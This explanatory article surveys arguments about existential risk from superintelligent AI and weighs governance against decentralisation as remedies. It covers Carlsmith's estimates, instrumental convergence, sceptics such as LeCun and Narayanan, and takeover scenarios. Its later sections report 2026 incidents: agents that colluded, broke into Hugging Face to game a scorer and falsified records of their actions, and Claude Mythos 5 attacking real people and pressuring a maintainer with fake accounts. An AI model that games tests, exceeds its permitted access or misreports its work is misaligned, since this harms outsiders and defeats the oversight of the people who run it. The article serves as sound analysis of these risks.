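# Existential risk from superintelligent AI, and whether governance or decentralisation can reduce it

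## What the terms mean and how the debate began

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future. Scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and it became a political question in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction. One commonly proposed remedy is governance, which means laws, treaties and inspections that limit who may build the most capable systems and how. Another is decentralisation, which means spreading AI widely so that no single system or owner dominates. Supporters of each often see the other as part of the danger, because rules strong enough to stop a reckless project give great power to whoever enforces them, and nobody can recall a system once everyone has it.

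### The systems and the risk

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best people at physics, programming, negotiation and military planning would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers called model weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them step by step until the model's outputs score well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it and has the hardware can run the model, whatever its developer later decides. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For example, ten thousand chips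 that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days at full speed. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because training rewards what developers can measure. If a company rewards a coding agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) during training whenever its software passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write good software or to edit the tests, because both earn the same reward. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Agents already do things nobody wanted, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, but people could still shut those agents down.

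The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), who described it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as a threat of early extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to what humanity could become. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates for good, reaches the height of its technology in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins itself. A world regime that permanently blocked all technological change would count as stagnation even if it killed nobody. A remedy that prevented extinction by setting up a permanent tyranny could therefore itself be an existential catastrophe.

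Bostrom ranks these risks above nearly everything else because so many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation. This calculation assumes, among other things, that a possible future life counts as much as an existing one, which many people reject. The case for worrying about AI does not really depend on it, because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a risk that would be serious even if only people alive today counted.

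Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. A model might find a way to train equally good models with half the compute. Its developer then uses the freed compute to train a better model, which finds the next improvement, and so on. Whether the loop speeds up or stalls depends on how much harder each discovery is than the one before.

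### What decentralisation and concentration can mean

People use the word decentralisation for at least three arrangements. The first is many developers, such as a dozen companies in several countries, each training its own frontier models and perhaps keeping the weights secret. The second is open weights, where a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter the model. A single company may still have done all the training, and it may stop publishing at any time. The third is distributed training, where the owners of many separate machines pool them over the internet to train one model. This group may also keep the weights secret.

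The differences matter when someone wants to stop a dangerous model. A government can order a dozen companies to switch off their models, but it cannot do the same with a file that a million people have downloaded. If a model is being trained across thousands of private machines, inspectors have no single site to visit.

Concentration, which decentralisation is meant to reduce, also has two meanings. Concentration of capability means that one AI system or actor has far more effective AI capability than all others. Concentration of power means that a small group of people has control over others that nobody can check or reverse. Suppose one laboratory's system is far ahead of every rival, and governments respond by putting the laboratory under a council of fifty nations, with courts that can overrule it. This ends the concentration of power, because no small group commands the system any more,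 but capability is as concentrated as before. If the system turns out to be misaligned, no other system is strong enough to restrain it, and the fifty governments may be unable to restrain it either.

### From Turing to the call for a prohibition

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk he gave on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", he said, and people should expect them to take control at some stage.

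In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Turing's colleague I. J. Good (1965), a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper, six years before it got this name. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

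Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined Good's proviso at book length. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control, that it might hide its aims until people could no longer stop it, and that it could take over the world to achieve them. By 2015 Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had voiced similar worries. Musk was also among the founders of OpenAI, who wanted AI to be spread widely rather than held by a few.

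On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. No leader from Meta signed. The statement contains no proposal, which helps to explain why both people who were building frontier models and people who wanted to stop them could sign it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of those raising the alarm had also invested billions in the companies concerned.

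The next big statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, did contain a proposal. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Because both conditions must be met, the public could still block development even if it were proved safe. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, some of them through a petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

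It is not entirely clear how much the statement would forbid. In the preamble, the organisers describe AI that significantly outperforms all people on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the bar at "most" cognitive tasks, which a company would reach sooner. Signatories also differ on the policy. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the institute that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

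The institute also commissioned a US poll of public opinion. It found that 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because people can oppose unregulated development without opposing superintelligence itself. The 64 per cent figure better supports the statement, though it comes from the statement's organisers.

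### AI in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated that measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI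 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When Hong (2026) tested six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard the group expects of employees. Benchmarks may greatly overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

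AI also does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, which is an early form of Good's loop. The closest outside look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks of conducting interviews and reviewing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that these numbers are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors,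 so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement of how much AI assistance contributed.

If the overall pace of progress really has doubled, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but had no part in the study. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. If compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where those two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain needs nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first.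 Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. But if overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives only about three. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of overall progress, and the best evidence for that estimate is secret.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot on a single task, gives some independent support for the direction of the effect, though not its size. Participants tried to make a training script run faster, and those working with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People were still involved in the work, as they still are at the frontier. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, could fully automate AI research.

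### The positions

Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would seek control if it were built. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that machines will have no urge to preserve themselves unless somebody programs one into them.

People who want to halt development think the danger is real and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so governments should agree to forbid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those who would supervise development expect it to continue and want binding rules, with inspectors and the power to stop a dangerous project. The two positions overlap. Russell reads the 2025 statement as calling for a ban that lifts once safety is proven, which would work much like a very strict licence.

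People who favour decentralising AI worry about whoever supervises it as well as about the AI itself. Some of them want open weights, while others just want more developers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up defensive technologies that do not rely on a central authority, an approach he calls d/acc. He also takes the risk of extinction seriously, and signed the 2023 statement on it.

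## The argument that superintelligence could end human control

People who want to halt AI development, supervise it or spread it more widely are responding to versions of one argument. Its holders do not predict that machines will become conscious or come to hate people. They predict that a system pursuing some unrelated goal would take control because control is useful. The argument has six premises:

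1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build such systems as agents that pursue goals.
3. Training shapes a system's behaviour without fixing its goals.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. A sufficiently capable system that sought control would get it.
6. Nobody could undo the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident in all six. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that makes the same case in *The Problem* (2024). In it, MIRI argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who builds it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act soon. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, started from similar premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*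 (2021) but arrived at about 5 per cent.

### Capable systems that pursue goals

MIRI's case that people can build such systems begins with hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can give a system ten times as many chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. MIRI also expects AI to pass quickly through the human range of ability. Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within a year. Go may be unusual, though. A commenter on the version of *The Problem* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the pattern fails for chess, mathematics and coding, and a defender of the essay conceded that its wording was hyperbolic. Slower progress would give people more warning, but it would not show that such systems are impossible to build. AI's recent solutions to famous open problems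 also make it hard to argue that human ability is a ceiling.

MIRI argues that companies have an incentive to build agents because completing long tasks and pursuing goals are nearly the same ability. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it always plays to win. A system that ran an engineering project for months would also need flexible plans and a fixed aim, and companies will pay for that. In 2021 Carlsmith thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the incentives would be weak, because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work. Companies now sell agents that finish day-long tasks, so the premise that the incentives are strong needs little defence.

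### Why training may leave the wrong goals

MIRI describes modern AI systems as grown rather than designed, because nobody writes goals into them or can reliably tell what their goals are after training. Developers may reward the wrong thing, which is called a failure of outer alignment. They may also reward the right thing but get a system that has learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training. MIRI considers this second problem, a failure of inner alignment, more fundamental. It compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar that stopped serving them well once they invented junk food.

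Researchers have seen small versions of both failures, several of which Thorstad (2026) collects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

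Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks such cases prove little about superintelligence, because the systems were so simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But MIRI's claim is about what a system pursues, and a model can pass an ethics test without ethics guiding what it does. OpenAI's agents broke into a stranger's computers in July 2026, even though any current model can explain why that is wrong.

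Testing can't easily show whether a system's goals are harmless, because a system waiting for a real opportunity to act on harmful goals would also behave well in a test. This is a fair reason for worry, but it also means that hardly any amount of good behaviour could count against MIRI's view.

### Instrumental convergence

The main reason to expect a system with the wrong goal to be dangerous rather than merely useless comes from two theses that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve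 almost any goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips stops people from switching it off and eventually turns them into paperclips.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form. They aimed to show that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can reach four final states, one by accepting shutdown and three by staying on. If the four states were assigned rewards at random, shutdown would lead to the best one only a quarter of the time. If staying on could lead to a thousand states, shutdown would lead to the best one about one time in a thousand. However, developers do not assign goals at random, and they can select for systems that accept correction.

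Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. The argument requires the third claim, but the usual examples support only the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system would have to care very little about people, or enormously about something else, to accept disempowering them in order to achieve its goals.

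This step from useful power to catastrophic power-seeking is the weakest in the argument, though it may still be right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses formal decision theory and finds some truth in the thesis. He doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing the agent's goals. But he finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which a superintelligence might have. Thorstad's objection works only if training gives AI systems values like those that stop him from robbing banks, so the dispute about power is largely about what training does.

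### Whether a takeover would succeed and last

MIRI asks readers to imagine superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and never rest. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments and manufacturing would slow them down, but expects them to avoid much of the delay. They would win a conflict for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one.

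In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the example of microscopic machines that spread silently into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to describe how a takeover would happen without such technology or nearly unlimited hacking ability. A system that sought power would also need computers, money, and either automated factories or human helpers to get it, and the people opposing it would have AI of their own.

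An AI system could kill people without aiming to. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that people could not survive in most of the states the Earth might be in. A system powerful enough to remake the planet would therefore probably make it unliveable unless somebody had taken care to prevent this. Still, extinction is a much stronger claim than permanent loss of control, because people might live on in comfort with no way of regaining power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why scattered populations would all fail to survive or adapt.

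People who argue that nobody could undo the result mainly point out that there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing it after it fails, but a superintelligence that had taken control could prevent the repair. Carlsmith expects smaller failures first and thinks they might provoke recalls, new laws or even global bans, but he doubts that people can rely on this. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies they would catch, and more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people notice. Some companies may also continue despite clear warnings, as countries have with climate change.

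### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into a forecast for 2070. The forecast concerns systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. Such systems could fall well short of superintelligence. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are all true.

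| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
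| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith's estimate is a product of probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. If the chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 80 per cent instead of 40, the total rises from about 5 to about 10 per cent. Treating it as certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe only raises the total from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent. Progress in AI since 2021 mostly affects the probabilities that people can build these systems and want to. If both are now certain and the other probabilities, including the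 one for alignment difficulty, are unchanged, the total is 9.9 per cent, nearly double the original estimate.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, even a little disagreement about each premise can produce such a range. Six probabilities of 86 per cent multiply to about 40 per cent, and six of 46 per cent multiply to about 1 per cent.

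### Does multiplication understate the risk?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's figure is much too low. He worked from a shorter version of the argument in the report's appendix, which has three premises: people can build the systems, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe once deployed. Carlsmith gives these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to just under 5 per cent. Soares gives them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. They differ most, by a factor of nearly five, on whether misaligned systems would take control.

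They also disagree about method. Yudkowsky describes a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster lists many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump an even chance of passing each of six stages on the way to the 2016 Republican nomination, which comes to less than 2 per cent overall. But a candidate who had passed four stages would be stronger than Silver had supposed, and would probably have a better than even chance at the fifth. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's remedy, which is to imagine at each stage a world where all the earlier ones have already happened.

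Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, two failures each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each failure then has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance of both is 41 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent found by multiplying 50 per cent by 50 per cent, because if the first failure happens, alignment is probably hard and the second is more likely.

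Carlsmith knew of the objection, and each of his probabilities is meant to assume that the earlier premises are true. He concedes that people find this hard to imagine properly. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100 per cent, so that every added premise lowers the total. A catastrophe might also come by a route that the premises leave out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people. In four, a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends to kill, and in the fifth nobody does. Humanity has to avoid all five, and if each independently had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

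It is just as easy to overestimate the risk by giving every imaginable route to catastrophe a few per cent, which adds up to a high total. Someone who guesses the overall probability directly still relies on all the steps without having examined them. Carlsmith's shorter version also comes to about 5 per cent, but he had tried to keep the two consistent, so it is a weak check on the first estimate. The objection is a good reason to suspect that 5 per cent is too low, but it does little to support 77 per cent, which depends on Soares's view that a misaligned system would almost certainly win.

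### Danger from obedient superintelligence

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape control. A superintelligence that did exactly what its users asked would still let some of them do terrible things. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s with chemical and biological weapons. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

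Nielsen's version of the argument drops the premises about machines' goals and instead assumes that there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and simple enough for a small group to use and destructive enough to end humanity. It also assumes that superintelligence would make the recipe easy to find, that somebody would use it, and that defences would come too late. Nielsen doubts that developers can solve the problem by training AI to refuse to help, because armies, criminals and people who believe in unrestricted knowledge will make versions that do not refuse. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

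Nielsen concludes that much alignment research may increase the danger. The technique that made ChatGPT polite also made it a successful product, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He would rather people worked on governance and defences outside the AI companies.

Nielsen admits that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and society has learned to manage most dangerous inventions. He also calls disasters that would kill billions but leave survivors existential risks. Still, people cannot reject his argument just because they find it absurd that a machine would seek power.

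### Decisive and accumulative risk

In most of these scenarios, one overwhelming event decides humanity's fate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, hackers can get into almost any household device, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust what they are told, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

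A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligence that reaches into nearly every part of society and grows stronger with each gain. In an accumulative catastrophe, many weaker AI systems each damage particular sectors, and the damage builds as the harms interact. None of these systems has to be superintelligent or seek power.

It is less clear why the collapse would be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse would be global but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test the idea. Her argument is more convincing as an explanation of how societies could become too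 weak to deal with a decisive threat.

### What each remedy would have to break

Governance could prevent several of the steps in the argument. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, which, if it held, would stop anyone from building the systems. It would start with an "off switch", meaning that governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on how to shut that work down. Less drastic rules could weaken the incentive to build agents, or keep a system out of use until its developer had shown that its goals were acceptable. The second kind of rule works only if inspectors can tell a safe system from one that merely behaves well in tests.

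Decentralisation does not affect most of the argument's premises. Having more developers does not make AI less capable or agents less profitable, and it does not by itself reveal what goals training has produced. It could undermine the premise that a system seeking control would get it, because other systems might stop it. Those systems must be comparably capable, so decentralisation fails if one system becomes far more capable than the rest, however many developers there are. They must also act in people's interests. As Carlsmith points out, no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless beside humans, and many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position.

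Nielsen's argument implies that spreading powerful AI also spreads the means of destruction, so supporters of decentralisation have to show that defences would spread faster. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings. She thinks the world also needs central control, modelled on the rules against nuclear proliferation, to address decisive risk.

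## The sceptics, and the evidence so far

The argument for catastrophe depends on AI systems seeking power and being able to take it. Some sceptics deny that they would seek it, others deny that they could take it, and a third group complains that no evidence could settle either question. For years both sides relied on analogies with evolution, chimpanzees or electricity. Since the summer of 2026 they have also had real incidents to study, in which AI agents attacked people and companies outside their tests.

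### Would machines want to survive?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He led AI research at Meta until he left in late 2025 to start his own company. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Animals want to survive because evolution removed those that didn't, and social species like ours also compete for rank. AI systems did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador concluded that they will have no such drives unless somebody builds them in.

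Stuart Russell's standard reply illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and can't do so if somebody switches it off. In a public argument with Russell in 2019, LeCun answered that a designer would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He expects future systems to choose their actions according to objectives that engineers have written, including limits on harmful behaviour. He also thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

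If LeCun is right about the design, the premise that training leaves a system's goals uncertain would be false. But frontier companies are building agents out of language models, and nobody writes those agents' objectives in the way he describes, so his reassurance mostly applies to machines that don't exist yet.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, is some evidence of how AI agents behave. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly alone. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged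 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They attacked even though they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned task.

These agents did not try to preserve themselves. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same investigation describes some that deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. LeCun's claim about survival instincts holds up quite well here, but it offers little reassurance, because the agents still sought information and access to other people's computers. They did so because both looked useful for getting a high score, which is roughly the behaviour Russell's coffee robot was meant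 to illustrate.

The incident was also far from an attempt to take over the world. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", though they did try to deceive the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified records of the agent's actions, all of them small trials. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how well the company's safeguards had worked.

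### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Their argument doesn't require AI systems to be harmless. After somebody invents a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital system for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in use.

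Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a distinction between capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change the world. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. AI adds to those tools. People also decide how much power to give each system, and they usually want to see it work on small things first. A company would not let an AI system run its supply chain if the system had already misunderstood simpler orders, so a paperclip maximiser would probably fail visibly at something minor long before it could do real damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence has unlimited returns. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

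They think nobody can say which dangers will arise, so they prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. If AI makes fraudulent emails more convincing, for example, better filters and banking checks will help no matter which model the criminals use. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such policies would be hard to enforce, and that a world relying on a handful of models would be more fragile, since one flaw could affect everybody.

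This is the best sceptical argument, and much of the evidence fits it. Models with extremely high benchmark scores still fell short of normal professional standards when Epoch AI tried them on its own work. The July attacks also exploited ordinary security failures, which standard security measures can fix.

However, slow adoption protects society only from systems that somebody has to adopt before they can do harm. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Hugging Face had not bought it or agreed to trust it with anything. The agents took access that nobody had given them, a possibility the paperclip example leaves out. AI companies also adopt their own systems almost immediately and use them for the research that produces the next ones, and a hospital's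 caution does not slow this down.

The two camps are closer than they look. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay on their common ground with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such AI to take much longer, and ordinary methods of control to improve along the way. Their disagreement with the pessimists is therefore largely about speed. A sceptic who came to expect very fast progress would lose much of the reason for scepticism.

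### Can anyone test the argument?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, complained that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and that only the predicted catastrophe could decisively test it. They said the pair count misbehaviour by AI systems as confirmation and can explain good behaviour away.

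The complaint is fair about the most confident versions of the argument. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so a probability of extinction above 90 per cent cannot come from data. But researchers can test some of the argument's premises on existing systems. For instance, if training reliably gave models the goals their developers intended, models should behave the same way whether or not they expect to be scored, and they should refrain from acts that they themselves call harmful.

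The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested the second by accident. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

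To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would answer that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

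The model correctly guessed that the targets in the replays were simulated, but its guess was wrong in July, when it was dealing with a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as a failure of alignment even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation. GPT-4o's sensible moral answers reassured Thorstad, but that evidence looks weaker because Mythos 5 could also give the right answer when asked.

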